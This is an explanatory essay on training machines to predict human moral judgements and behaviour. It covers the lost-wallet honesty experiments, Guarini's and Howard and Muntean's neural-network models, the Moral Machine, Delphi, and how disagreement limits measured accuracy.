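# Predicting Moral Behaviour from Data and Understanding Morality in Artificial Agents

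## What is moral behaviour data, and what can be predicted from it?

Moral behaviour data, or moral data for short, are records of how people judge, choose or act in situations where an action could be right or wrong. Researchers use them to train computer systems to predict people's judgements or actions in new cases. This work belongs mostly to machine ethics, which studies whether and how artificial systems can have moral capacities. Philosophers disagree about what such a system has learned when it predicts correctly.

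Take a simple case. A woman finds a wallet at a bus stop. It holds fifty euros, a key and a card with the owner's email address. She writes to the owner that evening and hands the wallet back the next day with the money still in it. A researcher who wants to turn this event into data has to decide what to write down, and might end up with one row of a table:

| Place | Money inside | Personal items | Way to reach the owner | Act | Label |
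|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus stop | €50 | Key | Email | Contacted owner, returned everything | Right |

The first four columns record circumstances and the fifth records the act. Two observers with the same checklist would probably fill in these columns the same way. They might disagree about the label, because somebody chose "right" after looking at the rest of the row rather than observing it at the bus stop. The table also has no column for how long the woman hesitated or whether she needed the money. Those can be included only if the researcher thinks of them and has some way of finding out.

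Alain Cohn and colleagues collected thousands of rows like this for a study published in *Science* in 2019. Their team handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries, varying the money and personal items inside. They counted a wallet as reported when the recipient emailed the supposed owner. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, recipients reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with a small sum. In 38 of the 40 countries, recipients were more likely to report a wallet if it contained money.

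"Reported" still describes an act, but the study used it as a proxy for civic honesty. That was contentious in China, which had the lowest reporting rate, at 7% for wallets that held personal items and no money. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment there in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*. They got a similar rate of email replies, but a markedly higher level of honesty when they counted the wallets they could recover. A receptionist who locks the wallet in a drawer and waits for the owner to come back counts as honest only on the second measure. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *Civic honesty around the globe*.

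Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, three of the researchers behind the original study, disputed the replication's cultural explanation that people in collectivist regions express honesty by keeping a wallet safe. They traced that result to an error in the statistical model, and the relationship disappeared once they corrected it. Their objection does not resolve the measurement problem, because the choice of measure still partly determines what a system trained on the data learns to label "honest".

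### Verdicts, hypothetical choices and conduct

The wallet experiments recorded actual conduct, which is slow and expensive to collect because somebody has to buy the wallets, hand them in and wait. Verdicts, meaning judgements that an act is right, wrong or neutral, are much faster and cheaper to collect. A researcher can describe the bus-stop case in two sentences, ask a hundred people whether the finder acted rightly, and have their answers by the evening. Many data sets record only the verdicts, without the reasons behind them.

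Moral data can also consist of choices in hypothetical situations, which have no real consequences. Dilemmas about self-driving cars are the best-known source. In one version, the car cannot stop and must hit one of two groups. If it hits two elderly men, two elderly women and a dog, both women die and the others are severely injured. If it hits a young woman with a boy and a girl, one child dies and the other two people are severely injured. The respondent chooses between the groups, and the choice becomes a row in the dataset. A large part of the method's appeal is that nobody could deliberately collect real behaviour in situations like this.

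One research project can collect data both on what people say they would do and on what they actually do. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs ...*, first asked 1,052 people in eight Chinese cities to imagine finding a wallet and to rate how likely they would be to report it. A further online experiment with 1,670 participants tested messages meant to encourage reporting. People who saw a message assuring them that the wallet was not a scam were less willing to report it than people who saw no message. The team then turned in 660 real wallets at hotels, pharmacies, police stations and cultural institutions in Shanghai and Beijing, and recorded what the staff did with them.

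One kind of record is easily mistaken for another. Someone may sincerely judge that a person who finds a wallet ought to return it, predict that she would return it herself, and then keep one she finds. Data sets of her judgements, hypothetical choices and conduct would then differ on the same question, even if each were recorded correctly.

The contents of a dataset limit what a system can reasonably predict from it, and people want different kinds of prediction. The simplest is a prediction of what somebody will do, which later conduct can prove wrong. Untrained human forecasters do not always predict behaviour well. The University of Zurich, in its statement on the 2019 study, reported that many academic economists and members of the public expected people to return wallets containing large sums less often, but people returned them more often. Counting past cases would have predicted the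 direction of the effect more accurately than the experts did.

They may instead want to predict what people will call right. That prediction is correct if it matches the judgements people later give, regardless of what those people do with wallets themselves. A system could correctly predict both that a receptionist will not email the owner and that nearly everyone will say she should have.

They may instead want to know what is right, but no column in the table records this independently of somebody's judgement. A developer who trains a system on verdicts and presents its output as moral advice has either treated the verdicts of certain people as correct or brought in a standard from outside the data. Much confusion about "moral AI" comes from users treating a system built to forecast opinion as an authority on ethics.

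### Training, testing and generalising

With several thousand rows, the researcher can now train a classifier, a system that assigns a label to a described case. The classifier is a formula f with many adjustable numbers. It takes the circumstances in a row, x, and produces a guess, f(x), at the row's recorded label, y. At first the guesses are close to random. Training compares each guess with y, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. It ends when further adjustments stop improving the guesses.

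A good score on the training rows shows little about how well a program predicts new cases. A program that stored every row could look up each answer and score 100%, then fail on the next wallet. Researchers therefore keep some rows, called the test set, out of training. Accuracy on the test set is the share of its rows for which f(x) equals y. Researchers usually use the test set to estimate generalisation, which is success on cases outside the training data.

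Moral data can support a reliable forecast about a population but hardly any forecast about an individual, as the wallet figures show. Consider a test set in which half the wallets hold a small sum and half hold none. A classifier that always predicts "not reported" will be right for 49% of the wallets with money and 60% of those without, or 54.5% overall. One that predicts "reported" whenever there is money will be right for 51% and 60%, or 55.5% overall. Using the experiment's central variable therefore improves accuracy by only one percentage point, even though money raised the reporting rate almost everywhere.

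Adding a column for the country would help much more, because national reporting rates ranged from 7% to 76%. For Chinese wallets with personal items and no money, a classifier that always answered "not reported" would be right 93% of the time without using any information about individuals.

The classifier would also be brittle. Hung and colleagues suspected that email was a poor way to reach people in China, where ordinary citizens seldom use it, so they put a code on each wallet that opened a page in WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app. The reporting rate was 59.3%. On these wallets, the same classifier would be right about 41% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments' reporting rates directly because the experiments differed in several ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to WeChat, but the classifier's accuracy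 would drop whatever the cause. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data estimates accuracy on more cases of that sort, and the estimate can fail when circumstances change.

### Machines that act on moral decisions

Unlike a classifier, which only assigns labels, an artificial moral agent is built to make moral decisions and act on them. Such an agent can be quite simple. For example, engineers have worked on a prototype robot vacuum cleaner with an ethics module that takes the lives of animals into account, so that the machine does not simply suck up a ladybird in its path.

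"Moral" covers a wide range of machines here. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted them into a classification that the field still uses:

- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Cash machines that check the balance and cap daily withdrawals belong here, as do the devices that warn pilots of a collision.
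- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor thought machine ethics should aim at explicit ethical agents, since implicit ones are too modest a goal and full ones may never exist. He described explicit agents as acting *from* ethics, not just *according to* it. A cash machine that pays out the correct sum acts according to a norm of honesty without consulting one. Others hold that a "bright line" separates full ethical agents from everything else. In an earlier paper, Moor distinguished two forms of this view. One is that only full ethical agents count as ethical agents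 at all, and the other is that no machine can become a full ethical agent.

There are two main ways to build such a machine. In the top-down approach, programmers choose moral principles and write them in as rules, and the system derives what to do in each case. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are a familiar example of how hard this derivation can be. His First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. As Moor points out, that could oblige household robots to leave home and roam the world preventing accidents. Even "return lost property to its owner" needs much more detail before a machine can apply it, such as whether it covers a single coin on the pavement.

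In the bottom-up approach, the system finds its own pattern in labelled cases, with no principle stated in advance. Moor allowed for this approach too, mentioning neural networks as one way a machine might acquire ethical insight, and the philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean later designed a model of a moral agent that learns this way. The designer no longer has to settle moral theory first, but nobody may be able to reconstruct how the system reached a particular decision, and its behaviour in unfamiliar cases is harder to predict. Hybrid systems start with a fixed framework of values and use learning to adapt it to particular contexts.

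Bottom-up machine ethics depends more on human records than some other kinds of machine learning do. The Go-playing program AlphaGo trained on games between people, but its successor AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules and improved by playing against itself, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Morality has no agreed scoring rule like this, so a system that learns morality gets its labels from people, either directly or through a standard they choose to build in.

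Moor suggested judging a robot's ethical competence either by comparing its decisions with those of humans or by asking it to justify its own. He thought the justifications would be more credible evidence, because humans so often disagree about ethics. A test set allows only the comparison. A system could therefore score very well on the woman at the bus stop, and on thousands of people like her, and still miss her motive, because her row in the data would be the same whether she wrote to the owner out of concern for him or out of fear of looking like a thief. It could also miss what is right, since people can be wrong both in what they do and in what they approve of. It may lack moral understanding, which on most accounts requires some grasp of why returning the wallet is right, though philosophers disagree about what that grasp involves. And it may lack feeling, since a system can predict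 what sympathy or guilt will lead her to do without having either.

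## How does a machine learn to classify moral behaviour from examples?

Philosophers built two of the early systems that learned moral verdicts from examples, with a dispute in ethics in mind. Marcello Guarini published work on his networks from 2006 onwards, and Don Howard and Ioan Muntean developed their model between 2014 and 2017. Both systems are now outdated, but they are simple enough that a reader can follow a case from its description to its label.

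Generalists hold that moral judgement rests on principles, and particularists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as the "forefather" of particularism, because he thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that ethics ultimately concerns particular cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* contrasts an ordinary killing, which is wrong, with a permissible one where the killer had no other defence against a fatal attack. On the particularist view, whether a killing is wrong depends on the features of the case rather than on a principle against killing.

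Particularists still have to explain how people sort cases without using principles. Jonathan Dancy, among the best-known and most radical particularists, suggested that neural networks might help, because a network that learns from examples and then sorts new cases correctly seems to judge without principles. In *Rules*, Paul Churchland also looked to neural networks to explain how people store and apply moral knowledge, which he treated as closer to a skill than to a list of rules. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) trained such networks and used them to question Dancy's suggestion.

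### Guarini's networks

According to Howard and Muntean's *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), Guarini trained his early networks on a narrow range of cases in which X killed Y in various circumstances. He then had them classify a separate set of test cases as "permissible" or "impermissible".

He used simple recurrent networks, which take in a description one piece at a time. Suppose the case is "X killed Y in self-defence". The coder turns each piece into a list of numbers, for instance with a 1 in the position reserved for "killed" and 0 everywhere else. Between the input and the output sits a hidden layer, a set of units whose values nobody chooses by hand. At step t the network computes those values as

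h(t) = g(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1))

Here x(t) is the current piece of the description, and h(t−1) holds the hidden values from the previous piece. W and U are tables of numbers, and g squeezes each result into a fixed range. The second term lets "killed" still affect the result when the network processes "in self-defence". After the last piece, an output unit combines the hidden values into a single number, and a cut-off turns that number into a verdict. Training adjusts W, U and the output weights.

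When a network's output differs from the label, more training may correct the output, but the label could also be wrong. Guarini considered using contrast cases to test and revise classifications. In this method, one compares a doubtful case with another that differs from it in one respect, and asks whether that difference can justify a different verdict.

A network might classify it as impermissible for X to drown Y for an inheritance, but permissible for X to let Y drown for the same reason. The two cases differ only in that X kills Y in the first and lets Y die in the second. Someone who thinks this difference is too small to justify different verdicts has to change one of them, presumably the second. To defend both verdicts, they would have to say that killing counts more heavily against an act than letting die, which is already a kind of principle.

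Guarini called principles of this kind contributory, meaning that a feature counts for or against an act but does not necessarily settle the verdict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that killing adds −3 to an act's score, self-defence adds +4 and revenge adds −2, and that an act is permissible if its total is above zero. Killing in self-defence then scores +1 and killing for revenge scores −5. The exceptionless rule that killing is always impermissible is false in this system, but the contributory principle that killing always counts against an act is true, because the −3 is included whenever somebody kills.

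Howard and Muntean interpret Guarini's results as showing that particularism is stronger than it might seem, because his network classified cases without any exceptionless moral principle. But they note that the network still needed some contributory principles, which Guarini argued were central when cases had to be reclassified.

Dancy's own position is harder to accommodate, because he also rejects fixed contributions. Suppose a man borrows a book from a friend. Normally, the fact that he borrowed it is a reason to give it back to her. But if he then learns that she stole it from a library, it may be no reason at all to give it back to *her*. Dancy holds a view called holism about reasons, on which this is true of reasons generally: the same feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason for it in another.

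A network with no hidden layer cannot represent the borrowed-book example, because it gives "borrowed" a single weight, say +2, and adds that weight whatever else is true. In a network with a hidden layer, one hidden unit can switch on only when the book is both borrowed and stolen, and subtract 2 from the score. Borrowing then contributes 2 in the ordinary case and 2 − 2 = 0 when the book is stolen. Networks probably appealed to particularists because nobody had to write down the exception in advance.

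Guarini therefore had to examine how his trained networks used their hidden units. Each case's hidden-unit values give it a position in a space with one dimension per unit, and the network places cases it treats alike near each other. He found a thoroughly holistic reading of this space hard to sustain, while contributory standards helped to explain how the network had arranged the cases. He described a spectrum of reasons, from those that contribute the same thing in every case to those whose contribution depends on everything else in the case. The stolen book example falls between the two, because the reason's contribution depends on only one other fact.

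A trained network is, in one sense, an exceptionless principle. It is a fixed formula that gives the same label to the same description every time, and it covers every description that the coder can feed it. But it isn't the sort of principle generalists had in mind, because nobody could keep it in their head or teach it to a child. Guarini (2010) calls a standard surveyable if its length and complexity are restricted. Generalism is trivial if any formula counts as a principle, however long, so the dispute is interesting only if the principles have to be surveyable.

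Guarini's other argument against Dancy concerned analogy. People argue that one case is *more* like a second than a third. A locked drawer, for example, is more like a safe than an open shelf is, and someone who says this can usually explain in what respect. Guarini took surveyable contributory standards to be attempts to name those respects. He doubted that Dancy's particularism could explain why similarity comes in degrees if nothing general can be said about which features matter.

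The arguments about reclassification and analogy seem stronger than the evidence from the hidden layer. If the person who labelled the cases always counted killing against an act, a network that fits those labels well will contain that regularity, whether or not morality does. Killing is also the kind of feature that most plausibly counts the same way in every case, and a training set about borrowing, promising or telling the truth might have produced a messier space. Guarini accepted that the network alone could not offer reasons to anybody, and thought some further process would have to use its grouping of cases to reason from one case to another.

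### Howard and Muntean's artificial moral agent

Howard and Muntean were more sympathetic to particularism. In their chapter, they base their model, which they call an artificial autonomous moral agent, on the idea that moral agents should learn patterns from data rather than follow rules. They say the agent can "read the behavior of human actors, available as collected data", and sort that behaviour by the moral patterns it finds. In an earlier version, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent* (Muntean and Howard, 2016), the data describe typical human behaviour and the possible labels are right, wrong and neutral. Given a new situation, the agent should predict a behaviour consistent with its training set.

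The model amounts to a function with four kinds of input:

label = M(facts, actions, consequences, intentions)

The facts describe the situation before anybody acts. The actions are what the human actor, H, does about it, the consequences are what happens as a result, and the intentions are H's aims. Each input is a list of numbers, and Howard and Muntean use Ψ for the list that can represent mental states. M is the neural network, which nobody specifies directly because training is meant to find it.

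Howard and Muntean adapted their worked example from a 1974 essay on "lifeboat ethics" by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin imagined a lifeboat with fifty people aboard and room for ten more, and a hundred others swimming in the sea. He meant it as a metaphor for rich and poor countries. The example suits a table of numbers well because people and places in a boat are easy to count.

Here are two rows in that style. Both are invented for illustration, as are the labels.

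| | Row 1 (invented) | Row 2 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: people in the boat | 50 | 50 |
| Facts: free places | 10 | 10 |
| Facts: people in the water | 10 | 10 |
| Action: people H takes aboard | 10 | 10 |
| Consequence: people who survive | 60 | 60 |
| Intention (Ψ) | 0 = to save lives | 1 = to collect a bribe |
| Label | Right | Wrong |

H does the same thing in both rows, and the same sixty people live. A network trained on rows like these can learn to output "right" when Ψ is 0 and "wrong" when it is 1, and it might then do well on new lifeboat cases with different numbers of swimmers.

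The rows for the bribe-taker and the rescuer differ only in the intention, a number that a person entered by hand. If the coder deletes it, the two rows have identical inputs and opposite labels, so the network has to give both the same output, p. With 1 standing for "right" and 0 for "wrong", the squared error over the pair is (p − 1)² + p², which is smallest at p = ½. Whichever way the network rounds, it classifies one row correctly and the other incorrectly, however long it is trained.

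Howard and Muntean say in their notes that H's intentions are "merely input data", with no special status, and that the model does not map them onto any internal function of the artificial agent. That makes the phrase about reading behaviour a little misleading. They count some artificial agents, along with animals, among the "behaviour readers", which respond to what others do without working out what is in their minds. In the lifeboat example, however, somebody has already judged H's intentions before the network receives the row of data. An observer on the boat would see ten people pulled from the water and perhaps some money changing hands, but would still have to decide whether H acted *for* the money or accepted it afterwards.

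The choice of flags also matters. Besides bribery, the notes include cases where H has a personal interest in saving a specific person, or wants the passengers' possessions and disregards their lives. Most people would judge a father who tries to save his own daughter first very differently from a thief. If a coder used one flag for both, the network could not distinguish them, and its classification of the father would depend partly on how many thieves were in the training set.

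A coder can enter a row that describes an impossible situation, such as twelve people taken aboard when only ten were in the water. Howard and Muntean note that factually impossible situations leave the agent with no options to choose from, and that a rule-based system can include constraints on the inputs, written as equalities or inequalities. A constraint such as "people taken aboard ≤ people in the water" would exclude this row. Somebody writes this rule by hand, but it is about boats and contains no moral principle.

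### Evolving the network

Most training adjusts a single neural network in small steps. Howard and Muntean proposed combining this with evolutionary computation, a family of methods inspired by natural selection. They argue in their 2016 paper that neuroevolution, which evolves neural networks, suits their model.

The basic method starts with a population of networks that differ at random. The program runs every network on the training cases and gives each one a fitness score, usually based on how many labels it matches. It discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and often combines parts of two good networks into a new one. It then repeats the procedure with the new population, perhaps for hundreds of generations. Selection uses only the scores, so nobody has to work out which weight caused which error.

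Howard and Muntean considered several ways to divide the work between evolution and a neural network. Evolution can be the main method, with the neural network supplying the initial population, or the two can work on a problem at the same time. They also briefly assessed an extension to NEAT, a method by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen that evolves a network's structure along with its weights. NEAT starts with very simple networks, and mutations add units and connections. A designer who uses evolution does not need to know beforehand how complicated a moral pattern will be.

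The designer can include conditions besides accuracy in the measure of fitness, such as simplicity, speed or the number of hidden layers, and these affect which network wins. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that there are twenty training cases and that a network's score is the percentage of labels it matches, minus half a point for each connection. Network A matches nineteen labels with 12 connections and scores 95 − 6 = 89. Network B matches all twenty with 40 connections and scores 100 − 20 = 80. A is fitter, although it gets one case wrong. A designer may have good reason to prefer A, because B may have used its extra connections to memorise the odd case out, and A may well do better on new lifeboat cases.

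### When the networks and a label disagree

Suppose the best networks all classify one training case differently from its label, as network A does. The designers could keep training, or decide that the label is mistaken and change it to match the networks' output.

Changing the label might be right. People mislabel rows through haste or inconsistency, and a network that has fitted all the other rows can help find these errors. A miss on a training case is also informative, because the network still got it wrong after training had adjusted it towards that label.

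There is also a philosophical defence. The philosopher Frank Jackson, whom Howard and Muntean discuss, distinguishes the moral opinions people start with from the mature version that remains after they weed out inconsistencies and counterintuitive parts. It is not strange for someone to give up a verdict when she finds that it clashes with all her others.

But the networks can detect only that a case does not fit the pattern in the rest of the data, and several things could cause that. Suppose there are twenty lifeboats, each with room to spare. In nineteen of them H takes the swimmers aboard and the label is "right". In the twentieth H refuses a swimmer, and the label is again "right". A good network will have learned that rescue goes with "right", so it might well answer "wrong" for the twentieth. The coder may have pressed the wrong key. The swimmer may have been carrying a weapon, and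 the table has no column for weapons. Or the case may be a real exception that the coder judged correctly and most people would have missed. The network would give the same answer in all three situations, so the designers can't use that answer to work out which one they are in.

Agreement among several of the best networks adds little evidence that a label is wrong, because they learned from the same rows under the same fitness measure and so are largely not independent. If that measure rewards simplicity, the best networks will tend to misclassify odd cases for the same reason network A did, even if every label is correct. Higher accuracy after a label is changed is not evidence that the change was right either. If a network matched nineteen labels out of twenty and somebody edits the last one to agree with it, its accuracy rises from 95% to 100% without any change in the network.

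Guarini's contrast cases would be a better test. The designers could compare the case with its nearest neighbour in the training set, state exactly how the two differ, and ask whether that difference justifies a different verdict. People who had seen neither the original label nor the networks' output could also judge the case. If their verdict matched the networks' output, the original label would look like an error. Without such a check, the networks' output shows only that the case is an outlier, and the designers decide that it is an error.

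This should especially worry particularists, whose central claim is that a case can be a genuine exception to every pattern so far. If people correct the data whenever a case breaks the pattern, the data will contain no exceptions, and the trained network will make morality seem more regular than it is.

### Learned dispositions as virtues

Howard and Muntean say that their model illustrates particularism and "a form of virtue ethics for machines". Virtue ethics is the family of theories that puts a person's character ahead of rules and outcomes. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, gives the example of somebody who risks herself to save another because that is what a courageous person does, not because a rule requires it or because she has calculated that it leads to the best outcome.

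Howard and Muntean start from the agent, unlike models in machine ethics that start from individual actions. They see character in a trained network because training develops dispositions, or standing tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Just as glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf, a trained network is disposed to classify bribery as wrong even when it is switched off. *Artificial moral agents* (Muntean and Howard, 2014) had already proposed a version of human virtue ethics adapted to artificial agents.

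They also compare virtue to skill, quoting the philosopher Julia Annas, who argues that the practical reasoning in exercising a virtue resembles that of someone exercising a practical skill. A pianist gets better by playing, and learns much that she could not write down. A network also improves over many cases, and stores what it learns in its weights, where nobody can read it as a list of instructions. Stenseke notes that, for the same reason, several writers have found it natural to pair virtue ethics with neural networks, which can pick up context without general rules.

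A computer running a neural network follows rules for multiplying and adding. Those rules don't specify when to take a bribe, any more than the chemistry of a nerve cell does for a person. Some people have argued that computers can't be virtuous because they follow rules and virtuous people don't, but that argument confuses rules for arithmetic with rules for conduct.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to whom the learner imitates. An apprentice in virtue is supposed to learn from people who are good at it. The 2016 model learns from how people typically behave, and a learner that copied them would often do nothing, since most people who received a wallet without money in the wallet experiments did not report it. The labels are meant to correct for this by marking which typical acts are wrong, but then the good judgement that a virtue needs comes from whoever wrote the labels. Howard and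 Muntean call the analogy between moral development and machine learning convoluted, and leave a deeper analysis for another occasion.

Howard and Muntean's phrase "moral competency" needs similar care, because philosophers often distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs by any means, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. The lifeboat network is arguably competent in a modest sense, since its label depends on the bribe and changes when Ψ changes from 0 to 1. But the network receives only the number. If the coder had used the same column to record whether H was left-handed, and had labelled the left-handed rescuers "wrong", training would have produced the same network with the same weights. The network has therefore learned a stable tendency that tracks a morally relevant feature for as long as someone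 records that feature accurately in the column. Howard and Muntean can call this tendency a competence because they hold a functionalist view of morality, on which moral properties depend on the roles they fill.

Other researchers were slow to build on the idea. Stenseke reported that *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues of more than fifty implementations, included none that focused mainly on virtue ethics. He knew of only a handful of published articles on building artificial virtuous agents, and found no implementation details in any of them. Howard and Muntean did, however, offer their code and data on request. Stenseke adopted their functionalism in his own design, which he later included in his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025).

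The larger change came when networks could take in ordinary sentences. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a system whose input is a short description in English, so nobody had to count swimmers or define Ψ. Delphi learned from people's judgements, for example that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. The writer still chooses what to include, and a sentence about a rescue mentions the bribe only if the writer knows about it.

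## How accurately do machines predict human moral judgements and choices?

Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi predicted the correct judgement in 92.8% of new cases. How good that result is depends on what counts as correct. Researchers can compare a prediction with the verdict most people gave, the average of people's ratings, or one particular person's answer. Because people disagree, the same machine can do very well by one standard and only moderately by another.

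### How disagreement limits accuracy

A machine's measured accuracy at predicting moral judgements depends partly on whether it is scored against individual people or against the majority. Suppose people judge three acts right or wrong, splitting 90/10 on the first, 70/30 on the second and 55/45 on the third. A machine that gives one verdict per act does best by siding with the majority each time. It will then match a randomly chosen person's judgement 90%, 70% and 55% of the time, or about 72% on average. More data can't raise that average while the machine has to give the same answer for everybody. If researchers score the same verdicts against the majority label, the machine's accuracy is 100%.

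| How people split | Best verdict matches a random person | Best verdict matches the majority label | Two random people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 90% | 100% | 82% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 100% | 58% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 100% | 50.5% |
| Average | 72% | 100% | 63.5% |

The last column gives the chance that two randomly chosen people agree, p² + (1 − p)², where p is the majority's share. The machine agrees with a random person more often than another person does because it always takes the majority's side. A claim that a machine is "better than humans at predicting moral judgements" may reflect only this difference.

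The majority label can also differ from what most people think. If three people label the 55/45 case, at least two of them will hold the minority view about 43% of the time. Across the three cases, a machine that knew what most people think would match the majority of three random labellers only 78% of the time. A perfect score on labels like these would be a sign of a problem, such as test cases leaking into the training data.

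### Choices about self-driving cars

The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. It showed visitors dilemmas about self-driving cars and gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, which varied in the number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species of those at risk. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports that visitors generally chose to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

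These are descriptions of what people preferred on average. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues turned the choices into a predictive model in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), using data from 1.3 million visitors. They described each group by a list of numbers, x, and gave each visitor a list of weights, β, one for each feature. The model's probability that the visitor spares group A rather than group B is

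P(A) = Φ(β · (x_A − x_B))

The dot means multiplying each difference between the groups by its weight and adding up the results. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability, so a total of zero gives 50%. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the visitors' weights to get one model for the whole population.

Averaging people's weights can give a different result from counting their votes. If two visitors slightly favour sparing a child over an older adult, with a total of +0.5 each, and a third strongly favours sparing the adult, with −2, the average is about −0.33. The combined model therefore spares the adult. Two of the three visitors would probably spare the child, so the model gets this case wrong when scored against the majority.

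The weights estimated for each person are also uncertain. A visitor made thirteen choices in a completed session, and the dilemmas used about twenty kinds of character. Thirteen either-or answers are too few to determine twenty weights, so errors in individual models are likely even if the average over a million people is fairly stable. How well that average predicts choices does not determine whether a car should follow it.

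### Judgements about sentences

Early attempts to predict judgements of acts described in ordinary sentences were not very accurate. In *Contextualized moral inference*, Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020) trained classifiers on short descriptions of behaviour from psychology experiments to predict which kind of virtue or violation each act was, not just whether it was right or wrong. Their best classifier scored 51.8% on 500 descriptions with ten possible labels, such as "honest" or "disloyal", and 65.8% on 132 violations in five categories.

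Much of that second score may have come from single words, since a version that received only the main verb of each sentence still reached 58.6%. The full classifier also handled negation poorly, labelling "Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par" as charitable. Other errors are more debatable. It was marked wrong for classifying a man who cheats his family out of their money as violating fairness rather than as disloyal, though many people would accept either answer.

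Delphi was trained on far more data. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, describes the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements assembled from four existing data sets. The team used it to train a language model with 11 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Given a situation, Delphi labels it good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and adds a short comment such as "it's rude". It handles some changes of context well. For example, it calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

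Jiang and colleagues arrived at 92.8% by asking three crowdworkers whether Delphi's answer was plausible in each of 1,000 test cases and taking the majority view. This is more lenient than asking people for their own verdict and checking whether Delphi's matches, because people can find an answer plausible without agreeing with it. If 80% of raters would accept either "it's okay" or "it's rude" for some act, a machine choosing between them at random would pass about 90% of the time.

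They also scored Delphi's labels automatically against the existing ones. In that scoring they merged "good" with "discretionary" because the boundary between the two is often unclear. This is sensible, but it means a system is not penalised for calling an admirable act merely permissible.

Other language models did worse than Delphi on the 1,000 cases. Without any examples, GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that such models have limited moral sense and need explicit moral teaching. But they also found that GPT-3 rose to 82.8%, above GPT-4's score, when it was shown thirty examples, which makes their conclusion less convincing. Thirty examples can't teach a model much morality, but they can show it what sort of answer is wanted, which Delphi had learned from over a million. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so we can't infer from the thirteen-point gap between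 it and Delphi how the models of 2026 would do.

Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, fewer than 2,000 judgements. Training on the full Norm Bank raised its accuracy to 93.2%. The underlying language model had probably already learned most of what Delphi needed from the ordinary text it was first trained on.

### Average ratings

Some researchers compare ratings instead of verdicts. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios and compared its ratings with people's average ratings. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

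That is a very strong result about averages, but a correlation does not measure how often two ratings are the same. If people's average ratings for three acts are 1, 2 and 3 and a model's ratings are 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 although every rating is wrong. A wide range of scenarios can also raise the correlation, because a model that can separate murder from helping a neighbour will achieve a fairly high one even if it orders the cases in between rather badly.

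Averages also hide disagreement. On a scale from −4 to 4, an act averages 0 if everyone finds it neutral, and also if half find it abhorrent and half find it admirable. Measured against the average, a model that predicts 0 is equally accurate in both cases.

The same model would do much worse at predicting individuals. Suppose one person's ratings differ from the average by about as much as the averages differ from case to case, and these differences are uncorrelated with the model's ratings. The person's ratings then have twice the variance of the averages, so the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.95 / √2 ≈ 0.67. The correlation is higher for averages because averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each person.

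### Centaur

Centaur was built to predict human choices in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) adapted Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, by training it on Psych-101, which contains over ten million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, written out as text. The work appeared in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

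Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for testing and measured the negative log-likelihood of their choices. For each choice, this is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model assigned to what the person did, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. These averages correspond to probabilities of roughly 64% (since e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64), 56% and 57% for the actual choice.

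This measure suits moral disagreement better than accuracy does, because it rewards a model for predicting the split. A model that assigns 99% probability to the majority verdict in the 55/45 case will incur a heavy penalty 45% of the time. A limitation is that even someone who knew the exact splits in the three cases above, but nothing about the individuals, would average 0.54 rather than zero.

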